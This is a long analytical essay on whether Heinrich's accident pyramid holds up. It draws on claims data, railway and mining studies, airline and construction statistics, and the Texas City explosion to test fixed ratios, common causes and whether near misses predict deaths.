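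Later figures also show no single pattern. Insurance Journal's *Industry Drill Down* (2024) reports similar declines for construction claims of every size between 2015 and 2022, from an average of 3.1% a year for claims over $500,000 to 3.9% a year for those under $25,000. Kipust's *Workers Compensation Large Losses* (2023) reports 43 claims of more than $1 million for every 10,000 lost-time claims in 2002, 50 in 2008, 33 in 2012 and 28 in 2021.

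The fall since 2012 combines two opposite trends. Claims that passed $1 million within two years of the injury rose from 12 to 15 per 10,000 lost-time claims. These injuries were severe from the start and often came from falls from height or vehicle accidents. Claims that took longer to pass $1 million, often for strained backs, fell from 21 to about 14, although the second figure, for 2021, must be largely a projection because Kipust presented it in 2023. The cost of a back injury depends heavily on how doctors treat it over the years, so part of the fall may have little to do with safety at work.

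These figures show that the ratio of small to large claims drifts, sometimes quickly and sometimes hardly at all. An insurer that applied a fixed ratio would have been badly wrong about the largest claims in 2001 but nearly right over the whole period from 2001 to 2005, and could not have known in advance which to expect. The claims data do not cover near misses or isolate the effect of a safety measure. DiDonato told PropertyCasualty360 that there was no "smoking gun" behind the decline, though automation may have been the main cause.

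The figures for deaths are less favourable to a fixed ratio. Marshall notes that non-fatal accidents in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years, but fatal ones by only 25.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) puts the American death rate at 3.4 per 100,000 full-time workers in 2015 and 3.3 in 2024. Employers recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, the lowest rate since the series began in 2003 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). But this base of the pyramid combines injuries with illnesses, and a 26% drop in illnesses accounted for much of that year's fall in cases.

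### A test that supports the ratio by mistake

The ratio did hold steady in American general aviation, meaning civil flying other than scheduled airline and similar commercial services. In *A Quantitative Test of the Predictive Validity of Heinrich's Accident Pyramid*, Onwuka (2020) compared the total number of these accidents with the number of fatal ones in each year from 2004 to 2013. Onwuka found "no correlation" and concluded that the pyramid was statistically invalid, but the data suggest the opposite.

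Onwuka fitted a straight line to the ten years of data:

Fatal accidents = 0.1946 × total accidents − 12.6

The conclusion rests on a p-value of 0.82, but that p-value tests whether the intercept, −12.6, differs from zero. The intercept is the value of the line when there are no accidents. Such a high p-value means that the data are compatible with a line through zero, which a fixed ratio requires. The p-value for the slope, which tests whether fatal accidents rise and fall with the total, is 0.0006, and the correlation is 0.89. Some correlation is inevitable because the total includes fatal accidents, but it is still 0.83 when they are subtracted.

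In each of the ten years, between 17% and 20% of the accidents were fatal. The ratio is fairly stable but very different from Heinrich's. The fatal share is this high because the official definition of an aviation accident already excludes most harmless events. Onwuka did not count near misses, and the data cannot show whether the ratio would stay the same after a safety measure aimed at, say, bumpy landings.

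### Comparing companies with many accidents and few

The most elaborate statistical test, by Singer, Marshall and Hirmas (2018), used records from more than 50,000 companies in Chile over 28 months. Marshall's project report describes the method in detail. Deaths are too rare to follow in a single company, so the researchers compared companies. If the pyramid is right, the share of accidents that are fatal should be the same across companies, so a company with half as many accidents as another of the same size should have half as many deaths.

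The model estimates each company's accident rate and the shares of its accidents that are minor, serious and fatal. A regression then tests whether these shares change with the accident rate. A slope of zero means the shares stay the same and the pyramid holds. A slope close to −1 means companies with fewer accidents have avoided only minor ones.

All the slopes were negative but very small, ranging by industry from −0.003 to −0.069 for serious accidents and from −0.012 to −0.100 for fatal ones. In manufacturing, the slope for fatal accidents was −0.072, so a manufacturer with half as many accidents as another would have about 47% fewer deaths, instead of the 50% that a fixed ratio implies. Singer and colleagues conclude that the pyramid is statistically invalid but that, "for practical purposes, the pyramid is valid".

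The method probably can't detect larger departures from the pyramid, so this result is not strong support for it. Companies that had any accidents had about eight on average, which is too few to reveal a company's own share of deaths. The model therefore blends each company's record with the pattern for all companies, and gives the general pattern as much weight as about 61 accidents. This makes the estimated shares similar, so the slopes will tend to be close to zero even if the true shares differ a good deal.

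Even the minus signs may be a product of the method, since slightly negative slopes could appear if the true ratio were identical everywhere. For example, if two companies have had only minor accidents, one with 2 and the other with 20, the model estimates that 0.057% of accidents are fatal at the first and 0.045% at the second, because the second has had more accidents without a death. Almost no company had a death, so companies with more accidents tend to get lower estimates. The few that did have one get much higher estimates, but the regression uses logarithms, which reduce their influence.

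Marshall acknowledges the more basic limit that the study does not follow companies as their accident rates change. Two companies can have the same ratio because one is worse at everything, from tidying floors to securing ladders. If the worse company then tidies its floors, the comparison does not show what will happen to its falls from ladders.

### A ratio for one kind of event

Defenders of the pyramid can reply that Heinrich restricted his ratio to similar accidents, while most of this evidence mixes different kinds. Marshall cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who recommended in 2001 that people build a separate pyramid for each immediate cause. Gallivan and colleagues allow that a fixed ratio may be reasonable when minor and severe errors have the same cause, though they had found only one safety study that analysed this, and it was about railways.

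The reply deals with the mixture of slips and falls. With separate ratios of 1 in 3,000 for slips and 1 in 3 for falls, the manager who halves the slips would be right to claim they had prevented half a major injury. But a narrow category can still be a mixture. A slip in a corridor is less dangerous than a slip at the top of a staircase, so a company that lays non-slip flooring only in its corridors will change the ratio for slips.

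To show that a ratio holds for one kind of event, a company would have to define the event and the grades of injury before it started counting. It would need to count slips the same way before and after installing the new flooring, perhaps with cameras, since workers might report fewer slips once they thought the problem was solved. It would also need similar sites without the new flooring, to allow for other changes over the same period. Most importantly, it would have to count the major injuries themselves.

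Testing whether the ratio is stable takes a lot of slips. Suppose a company has 100 sites, each with 3,000 slips a year, and each slip has a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a major injury. The company can expect 300,000 slips and 100 major injuries a year. If new flooring halves the slips and the ratio holds, it can expect 150,000 slips and 50 major injuries in the year after the flooring is installed. Even with this many slips, chance would leave the comparison between the two years' ratios uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

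By then the company would know from its injury records that major injuries had roughly halved, so it would not need to infer this from slips. The ratio would be useful only later, if the company laid the same flooring at other sites where people slip in the same places and for the same reasons.

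## Whether harmless events and grave accidents have the same causes

A company can learn how to prevent grave accidents from near misses without knowing any ratio, but only if the two share causes. For example, a train driver might pass a red signal through inattention but stop in time. If inattention also causes collisions, studying this harmless event might help the railway prevent one, even if it has never had a collision.

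The claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, near misses and accidents have the same kinds of causes, such as inattention or a badly written procedure. In the strong version, these causes also occur in the same proportions, so if inattention causes 20% of near misses, it also causes 20% of deaths.

In the doctoral thesis *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) argues that researchers have long confused Heinrich's ratio with the claim that harmless events and grave accidents have the same causes. The ratio can vary even when the causes are the same. Drivers on two lines may pass red signals for the same reasons, but if one line has catch points, which divert a train before it can hit another, it will have fewer collisions per missed signal. The ratio can also stay the same when a building firm doubles its workforce and has twice as many cut fingers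 and twice as many crane collapses, although the two kinds of accident have different causes.

The strong version does have one consequence for ratios, which Wright overlooks. Suppose a workplace has N near misses and A accidents, each with a single cause, and inattention accounts for the same share, s, of both. Then:

Accidents per near miss due to inattention = (s × A) / (s × N) = A / N

In the strong version of the claim that near misses and accidents have the same causes, every cause in a workplace produces them in the same ratio. That ratio could be 30 or 3,000 near misses per accident, but a signal missed through tiredness would have to be exactly as likely to end in a collision as one missed in fog. Removing any one cause would then cut near misses and accidents by the same percentage. A manager who uses a fall in near misses to claim prevented accidents is relying on this version.

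### Categories that fit almost anything

Heinrich had some evidence for the strong version. According to Wright, he analysed 50,000 accidents for his 1931 edition and gave each a single cause, such as faulty instruction, inattention or poor discipline. Each cause accounted for much the same proportion of major injuries, minor injuries and no-injury accidents. He didn't explain how he had chosen the causes, and he left the analysis out of later editions.

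In the 1980 edition, Petersen and Roos wrote that severe injuries have different causes from minor ones. In their figures, handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any temporary disabilities.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Heinrich's categories describe what people did wrong, while "electricity" describes what hurt them. The same inattention can leave a porter with a bruised foot or kill an electrician.

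Broad categories make it easy to find causes common to minor and serious accidents. Manuele notes that in the 1953 Pennsylvania study, hazardous conditions lay behind 94% of fatal injuries, almost the same share as for nonfatal ones. But that category covers both a loose floorboard and a leaking chlorine valve. Wright has a similar objection to a 1987 study by Lozada-Larsen and Laughery, who compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones at a Shell site in Texas. In both groups, nearly 30% of the accidents happened while people were assembling or dismantling equipment, but this describes what they were doing and does not explain why the accidents happened.

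Some of the evidence against common causes is also weak. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* calls the research mixed, and cites a Finnish study by Saloniemi and Oksanen as evidence that severe and minor accidents have distinct causes. Wright points out that Saloniemi and Oksanen used accident rates, working hours and construction volumes, and had no data on what caused any of the accidents.

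Another Finnish study, by Salminen and colleagues in 1992, did compare causes. It looked at 14 contributing factors in 20 fatal accidents and 79 other serious ones, and found that the distribution of factors differed significantly between the two groups. Work habits made up 11% of the factors in fatal accidents and 17% in the others, while organisational factors made up 11% and 7% respectively. But the study did not test which individual factors differed, and it had no separate group of near misses.

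### Wright's test on British railways

Wright's own test used 240 incidents involving train drivers at one British company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. Wright read each report, drew a tree of the events that led to the incident, and assigned causes from a list of 21, which included drivers' errors, faulty equipment, training and company procedures. An incident could have several causes, and Wright assigned 750 in total. When two people independently coded 14 of the incidents, they agreed on 29 causes and disagreed on 8.

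Accidents with deaths or injuries had an average of 4.6 recorded causes, compared with 2.9 for near misses. The difference may only mean that the company investigated the serious accidents more thoroughly. Wright therefore compared the levels of severity by each cause's share of all the causes recorded at that level.

Only three of the 21 causes had significantly different shares. The table shows these three, along with the combined figure for technical causes.

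| Cause | Share of causes, deaths and injuries | Share of causes, near misses | Significant in Wright's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors (faulty reasoning in an unfamiliar situation) | 10.2% | 2.3% | Yes |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% | Yes |
| All technical causes | 5% | 14% | No |

Wright, who published the test with the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004, calls this "qualified support" for the common-cause claim. Most of the causes behind accidents also appeared in near misses, which is good evidence for the weak version of the claim. The evidence that the proportions are the same is much weaker, because the 17 accidents with deaths or injuries yielded only 78 causes. If a cause made up 10% of those 78, its true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 17%.

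The share of technical causes was almost three times as large among near misses, a difference that would have been significant at the usual 5% level. Wright used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. This sensibly guards against false alarms, but it also makes real differences harder to detect, and here a failure to detect differences counts in favour of the claim that the causes are the same.

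The differences Wright did find may come from how the events were investigated. A panel of managers held a formal inquiry into every accident with deaths or injuries, whereas 106 of the near misses came from drivers' confidential reports. Wright suspects that managers are quick to identify training and procedures as causes, and that drivers may not notice their own knowledge-based errors. If so, the causes were more alike than they appear in the table.

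Wright also compared causes one at a time, whereas Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, frame the hypothesis as a claim about networks of factors. The difference matters if, for example, tired drivers and badly placed signals are both common in near misses but cause a collision only when they occur together. The lists of causes for near misses and accidents could then match even though the accidents came from a combination that was rare among the near misses.

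The test also left out why the near misses ended harmlessly. The confidential reporting system recorded whether a procedure, someone's action, a technical safeguard or chance had prevented harm, but Wright did not use these records in the comparison. Two drivers may miss a signal for the same reason, but one collides and the other does not because a signaller noticed the second driver's mistake.

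Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, later tested the claim on Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. Both railway studies compare fairly similar events. Wright's covered only incidents involving drivers and excluded those caused by the public, such as motorists at level crossings. A chemical plant's safety statistics cover a much wider range of hazards.

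### Why a twisted ankle says little about a gas release

The severity of an event depends on how much energy or poison it releases and on which barriers are still working. An 80 kg person who twists an ankle stepping off a half-metre ledge lands with about 400 joules of energy. Burning one kilogram of petrol releases about 45 million joules, more than 100,000 times as much. The barriers also differ, since handrails and good boots don't contain gas.

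Hale makes the same point in SHP's *Beyond the Safety Triangle* (2013). A large release of flammable chemicals will on average kill more people than objects falling from scaffolding, so major and minor injuries have few causes in common at this level. Wright reports unpublished work in which Hale found that almost all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. The employer could have prevented most of them without making the chemical process any safer.

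In 1993, Tinline and a colleague compared lost-time injuries with leaks of hazardous material at chemical plants and found little or no correlation. Wright objects that such counts can't reveal causes. This is true of individual causes, but if poor management were an important cause of both, plants with more injuries should tend to have more leaks.

An example from Manuele shows how barriers can fail without anyone getting hurt. A workplace produced a highly toxic, colourless, odourless gas in an enclosed area. Its detection and alarm system was old and often leaked gas. An auditor recommended replacing it, but management refused and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Workers were supposed to test the air before entering, but supervisors let them skip the test. Eventually the detector and the alarm both failed, and a worker walked in and died. None of the earlier failures would have appeared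 in a count of cuts and sprains.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015) observe in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* that industries whose record on minor injuries has levelled off are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents. The best-known case is BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

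The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a measure of safety. That rate did not accurately reflect process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's five American refineries and similarly concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

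### Near misses of the same type

These cases suggest a compromise view that near misses are informative about accidents that involve the same type of hazard and could release a similar amount of energy. The Texas City explosion supports this view. In the years before it, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most startups of the unit. These events were *precursors*, meaning that each completed part of a known path to an accident. They gave the refinery plenty of warning that could not be seen in its injury rate.

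The Dutch safety researcher Linda Bellamy similarly argued in 2015 that studying smaller accidents at work can help prevent major ones if both involve the same type of hazard. On this view, sprained ankles do not warn of explosions, but some personal injuries are related to process accidents. A worker's burn from a small chemical leak, for instance, may reveal a faulty valve.

Bellamy's work uses Storybuilder, a tool that represents each accident as a path through a diagram of failed barriers. RIVM's *StoryBuilder User Manual* (2012) reports about 23,000 accidents in its database, all investigated by the Dutch labour inspectorate. By the time of a presentation by Bellamy (2018), it contained more than 30,000 accidents at work and, in a separate model, 330 releases at major-hazard sites. But it had only 59 near misses involving major hazards, all from one company. The database is therefore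 much better suited to comparing deaths with lesser injuries than to comparing accidents with harmless events.

Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues take the same approach in *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites*, which covers 375 incidents over 20 years at Dutch sites subject to the EU's rules on major chemical hazards. They examine what happened after a process left its safe range. If a tank is overfilling, an instrument has to indicate the rising level, and an operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong and respond. A near miss in which the operator responded at the last minute is useful evidence about overfilled tanks because it shows which of these steps worked and which nearly failed.

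A study of blood transfusion supports the other half of the compromise, which limits the claim to events with similar potential for harm. Wright reports that Kaplan and colleagues sorted 371 reported events in 1998 by the harm they had caused or, for near misses, could have caused. The causes of near misses and completed errors differed significantly among events with no ill effects, but not among events with serious or minor harm, actual or potential. The study compared only three broad groups of causes (technical, human and organisational) and used a very strict significance threshold of 0.001, so the lack of a significant difference among the more harmful events is only weak evidence that their causes are the same.

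Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, estimates that about 80% of minor injuries have low potential to be serious, and finds that serious injuries and deaths often have different causes from lesser injuries. By this estimate, only about one minor injury in five is a useful warning of a more serious one.

It is hard to tell which events belong in that fifth. British train drivers judged that a third of the incidents they reported could have killed someone. Wright suggests that some drivers exaggerated to make managers take notice, while others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The people running the system tried their own rating scale, but it proved unreliable.

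Sorting by potential can also discard useful evidence. If a driver passes a red signal where catch points or the track layout rule out a collision, the railway records the incident as having no potential for damage or death. But the driver may have missed the signal for the same reason as a driver whose train was heading for a junction. The harmless incident is worth studying to find out why drivers miss signals, even though preventing it would have averted almost no harm. An organisation therefore needs to group events by type when looking for causes, and to consider each event's potential separately when estimating harm averted.

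A site-wide total of near-miss reports can fall while the risk of a grave accident rises. New Energy World, an energy magazine, estimates that an organisation of 3,000 people may collect 2,000 to 10,000 near-miss reports a year. Most are of little or no value on their own, such as a report that someone entered a work area without the right protective equipment. Suppose a site has 5,000 reports, of which 30 concern gas leaks. If leaks double the next year and all other reports fall by a tenth, the total drops by about 9%, although the risk of an explosion has probably risen. To find out whether the site had prevented any explosions, a manager would have to look at the 60 leaks and find out what stopped each one.

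## Whether more near misses predict more deaths

Near-miss counts could still be useful to someone who knows nothing about causes. If mines with more near misses in one year have more deaths in the next, an inspector with time to visit ten mines can choose the ten with the highest counts. This works as long as near misses are linked to later deaths, even if the ratio between them varies and they have different causes. Researchers have looked for such a link in mines, airlines and construction, and their results contradict each other.

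### Deaths in American mines

The strongest evidence for the pyramid comes from *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, in which Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Nearly half the mines dug sand and gravel, about a quarter stone and a fifth coal. Every mine must report injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal regulator, so Yorio and Moore could compare each mine's reports for one year with whether anyone died there the following year. They found 668 mine-years (one mine in one year) with at least one death. They counted a year with several deaths the same as a year with one so that a single disaster, such as the one that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, would not distort the results.

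Yorio and Moore express their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p / (1 − p). An odds ratio of 2 for an injury means that the odds of a death in the next year double with each additional injury. When an event is rare, its odds are almost the same as its probability. Of the approximately 215,000 mine-years in the data, roughly 3 in every 1,000 had a death. (They put the share of mine-years without a death at 86.3%, but their other figures imply 99.7%.) For a mine with a 3 in 1,000 chance of a death, an odds ratio of 6.63 would raise the chance to about 20 in 1,000.

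The table shows the odds ratios for each kind of event, first on its own and then adjusted for hours worked at the mine and the other kinds of event.

| One more of these in a year | Number reported, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio for a death next year | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
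| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before adjustment, every kind of event predicts deaths. The most serious injuries predict them best, and harmless events predict them least well. This roughly fits the pyramid, except that injuries without lost workdays predict deaths slightly better than injuries with them.

Yorio and Moore calculate from these figures that about 83 near misses would match the effect of one disabling injury. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply. Two near misses raise the odds by a factor of 1.08 × 1.08, and 25 are enough to reach 6.63. With the adjusted figures, the number is 16.

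### How much of the link is size

Most of the effect disappears after adjustment because larger mines have more incidents of every kind. A mine with 500 workers will normally have more cut hands, roof falls and deaths than a gravel pit with five, even if each hour of work is equally safe at both. In the adjusted model, doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a death by about 70%. Twenty-seven additional no-injury events would raise the odds by the same amount.

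Mines that went on to have a death had reported, on average, ten times as many injuries with lost or restricted days as other mines (5.48 a year against 0.53), but only about twice as many per hour worked. Two of the four adjusted odds ratios, those for the two most common kinds of injury, are too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. An inspector who already knew the hours worked at each mine would learn little about next year's deaths from its count of either kind of injury.

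Yorio and Moore warn that adjusting for hours may hide part of a real effect, because hours and injuries rise together. *Heinrich Revisited* therefore treats the unadjusted and adjusted figures as upper and lower bounds. The unadjusted figures are reasonable for deciding where to send inspectors, since more people die at large mines, but judging whether a mine is dangerous for its size requires the adjusted ones.

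Disabling injuries and no-injury events still predict deaths after adjustment. The odds ratio of 1.02 is small but applies to each event, so a mine with 30 more no-injury events than another of the same size would have about 80% higher odds of a death. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for those who favour near-miss reporting.

However, these events were far more dangerous than Heinrich's slips and stumbles. The law requires mines to report a short list of dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, floods, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. About three-quarters of the 22,140 events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, many of which could easily have killed someone. The mines reported nearly seven injuries for every event without injury, whereas Heinrich's ratio is ten accidents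 without injury for every injury. The study therefore supports counting serious precursors, but it has no data on the minor near misses that make up most of the pyramid's base.

The type of mine may also explain part of the result. Roof falls happen in underground mines but not in gravel pits. The model adjusts for hours, but not for what a mine produces or whether it is underground. If underground work is deadlier per hour, a mine's count of roof falls would predict deaths by indicating that the mine is underground. It might do so even if the count were no higher at dangerous underground mines than at safe ones.

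### The later mining paper

*Heinrich Revisited*, by Moore, Yorio and three colleagues, presents the same data to the mining industry. It focuses on the total number of working days that a mine lost or restricted because of injuries, which worked better than the regulator's categories. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year compared with mines that had none. Adjusting for hours worked reduced this to 2.7 times. The adjusted odds were about 1.8 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days, and no different for mines with 1 to 16 days.

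These figures form a neat pyramid, and the link for the worst group is too strong to put down to chance. But the researchers tried various cut-off points and chose 16 and 100 days because these best separated mines by their effect on deaths. A pattern found this way tends to look neater than it would in new data, and the researchers did not test the cut-offs on other mines or later years.

In the same paper, falls of rock from the roof or face made up 74% of the near misses but less than 15% of the deaths. Vehicles, conveyors and other powered haulage caused 29% of the deaths but only 0.4% of the near misses, presumably because the law does not require a mine to report a truck that narrowly misses someone. A mine could therefore have no reportable near misses while its trucks became more dangerous. There were too few deaths to divide by cause, so the researchers could not check whether near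 misses from roof falls predict deaths from roof falls.

### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

American airlines show the opposite pattern. In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration compared airlines by their rates of accidents and incidents, fatal or not. Whether a dangerous event kills anyone depends partly on luck, and non-fatal events are much more common than fatal crashes, so counting them seemed to give a steadier measure of safety.

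Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, and Alexander Wang tested this in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each major airline, they compared the rate of non-fatal events with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They calculated that chance as follows:

Risk of death per flight = V / N

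*N* is the number of flights. *V* is the sum of the shares of passengers killed on each flight, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a lower risk of death. From January 1990 to March 1996, the correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, a category that excluded accidents caused by turbulence and minor ones at the gate. In his slides for a 1997 symposium, *Up Where We Belong?*, Barnett observed that removing minor events, which ought to improve the measure, made it worse.

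Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, major domestic airlines' reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled, but the risk of death fell by a factor of three. Anyone who had used the earlier ratio to forecast deaths from reported events would have expected the risk to double and overestimated it by a factor of six.

The correlations between airlines are much weaker evidence than they look, because they depend on very few crashes. From 1987 to 1996, the large national airlines had 44.7 million domestic flights and 15 accidents in which passengers died. Many of these accidents killed only some of the people on board, so *V* came to less than 7 for the whole group. USAir accounted for more than half of that total, and American and TWA had no deaths. The correlations covered an even shorter period.

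TWA had 2.7 million domestic flights, so a single crash with no survivors would have moved it from joint safest to second worst, just behind USAir. TWA had such a crash in July 1996, when Flight 800 came down off New York and everyone aboard died, but the domestic figures exclude it because the flight was bound for Paris.

Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would have been an 11% chance of one airline having as large a share of the losses as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines' average, but from 1987 to 1996 it was about five times as high. Barnett and Wang concluded they had no good evidence of a real difference in safety between these airlines.

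This undermines their use of the correlations. If the airlines were equally safe, their death rates differed only by luck, and even a perfect count of near misses could not have predicted them. If the airlines did differ, a correlation of −0.34 across, say, ten of them would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. The safest reading is that non-fatal events did not help to rank these airlines. Dekker and Pitzer go too far when they write that passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents.

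### Construction in Finland and the United States

Dekker and Pitzer report a much stronger negative correlation, −0.82, between incident rates and deaths in Saloniemi and Oksanen's 1998 study of accidents in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. They take this to mean that the fewer incidents a construction site reported, the higher its death rate.

That reading is doubtful because most building sites never have a death, so a comparison of individual sites could hardly produce such a strong correlation. The figure more likely compares whole years, of which there were 15. Any two rates that moved steadily in opposite directions over those years would be strongly correlated. American airlines had a similar pattern, with reported events rising while the risk of death fell. If the Finnish figure does compare years, it describes how an industry changed over time and cannot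 show that a site with few reports is more dangerous than one with more.

John Mendeloff and Rachel Burns compared the construction industries of American states for 2003 to 2008. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) summarises the results. Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and several other southern states had few reported injuries but many deaths. California, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin were among the states with many reported injuries and few deaths.

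In *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, Mendeloff and Gray (2020) extended the comparison to 24 states from 1996 to 2014 and found a correlation of −0.37. Georgia's builders reported half as many injuries per worker as Wisconsin's, but their death rate was 2.5 times as high. With only 24 states, a correlation that far from zero would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the correlation was about −0.45 in each half of the period, so a few unlucky years don't explain it.

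This has affected policy. In 1999, opponents of a proposed law requiring firms to set up safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already had such a requirement and had above-average rates of lost-workday injuries. They did not mention that all three had death rates well below average.

### Which explanation fits which finding

Under-reporting at dangerous firms can make a positive link look negative. Suppose one builder has 100 injuries a year and reports 80, while another of the same size has 200 and reports 40. Judged by reported injuries, the second builder looks half as dangerous as the first, although it is twice as dangerous.

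This fits the American states well. Employers there can hide a sprained back much more easily than a death, and workers sometimes have reasons to keep quiet too. Injured workers wait seven days for compensation benefits in some states and three in others. According to Mendeloff and Gray, reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower in the seven-day states. They think that employers who suppress reports are often less committed to safety and also lose information about hazards.

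But under-reporting probably can't explain the whole gap. Georgia's death rate is 2.5 times Wisconsin's, while its reported injury rate is half. If its true injury rate were also 2.5 times Wisconsin's, Georgia's builders would have to report only a fifth as large a share of their injuries, a much bigger difference than the waiting periods produce. If the two states had the same true injury rate, Georgia's builders would need to report half as large a share. That is easier to believe, but then something other than the overall injury rate would have to explain why they die at a higher rate.

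The same arithmetic applies if safer firms encourage people to report. The best example is *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013), which compared union and non-union underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 29% to 83% fewer deaths and 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, the two measures hardest to distort through reporting. Yet they reported more injuries in total. The most likely reason is that union miners report injuries that non-union miners don't. An inspector who ranked these mines by total injuries would have tended to visit the safer ones.

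Rates alone can't show whether dangerous firms hide injuries or safe firms report unusually many, because both would produce the same gap in reporting intensity. Morantz's results fit either explanation, and both may be true.

If harmless events and deaths had entirely different causes, the correlation between them should be close to zero. Mendeloff and Gray make this point against critics who attribute their negative correlation to different causes. They also excluded deaths from road crashes and violence, which cause few non-fatal injuries. The negative correlation was even stronger among specialist trade contractors alone, which counts against another possible explanation, that the mix of work matters because heavy construction is deadlier than other building work.

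Where researchers find no link between less serious events and deaths, a better explanation is that the two have different causes. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) worked with ten construction companies and 17 years of records, and found no discernible association between deaths and the rate of recordable injuries. They report that the records cover over 3 trillion hours of work, but that would take about 88 million full-time workers for 17 years, so the true figure must be far smaller.

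Chance could also hide a link in data like these. Hallowell and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 workers and a true rate of one recordable injury per 200,000 hours worked, or about one a year. It has a 37% chance of recording none in a given year and a 26% chance of recording two or more. Deaths are rarer still, so differences between companies are mostly noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. In a small group, noise can also make them positive or negative. Chance is the best explanation for the airlines' correlations, but it does not fit a pattern that lasted for nearly two decades across American states.

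This makes the mining results look less contradictory. Disabling injuries and roof falls, which still predicted deaths after adjustment, are hard to conceal from a regulator. Injuries with lost or restricted days and other reportable injuries did not predict deaths after adjustment, and they are easier to leave out. If dangerous mines have more of these injuries but report a smaller share, the two effects could cancel out and leave an odds ratio close to 1. Disabling injuries and roof falls may also predict deaths better because they come closer to killing someone. The study can't separate these explanations.

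Most companies' near-miss counts are more like those at seven paper and board mills studied from 2023 to 2025 than like reports of roof falls. *Organizational variation in safety observation practices and their relationship to accidents*, by Jumppanen, Paasonen and Aaltonen, found no consistent link between injuries at the mills and the number of "safety observations", which included near misses, unsafe conditions and even good behaviour. Each employee had a target of ten observations a year, and bonuses depended on how many employees reached it. Reports dipped in the middle of the year and rose towards the end.

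### Predicting deaths and preventing them

Yorio and Moore conclude that mines that reduce their less severe incidents can reduce the chance of a death in later years. *Heinrich Revisited* goes further, predicting that fewer near misses will mean fewer deaths whether or not the two share causes, though it finds no fixed ratio between them and the size of the reduction is unknown. It suggests that managers who work on one kind of risk may improve workers' skills and the safety culture of the whole mine.

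Reducing near misses may reduce deaths, but the data do not show it. The researchers did not study any measure that reduced near misses or check whether deaths fell afterwards. Their models combine differences between mines with changes at the same mine, and a mine with many roof falls may have more deaths because of its geology, equipment or managers. If better management is what prevents deaths, the near-miss count only indicates which mines have it, and lowering the count in some other way would not bring the same benefit.

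Suppose three mines each go from 20 reported no-injury events a year to 10. The first bolts its roof more securely, the second replaces a hoist that kept breaking down but never with anyone on it, and the third stops reporting half its events. The adjusted odds ratio predicts the same 18% fall in the odds of a death next year for all three. The roof bolts may well have saved lives, but the new hoist probably did not, and the underreporting certainly did not. The forecast could still be right on average for mines with 10 events instead of 20, because few mines reach 10 by hiding half their reports. It becomes less reliable once managers have a reason to lower the number.

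To show that a measure prevents deaths, researchers would have to count the deaths at similar mines with and without it. If 3 in every 1,000 mine-years have a death and the measure halves that rate, they would need about 15,000 mine-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counted only near misses could be much smaller, but researchers would have to assume the link between near misses and deaths that the trial was meant to test.

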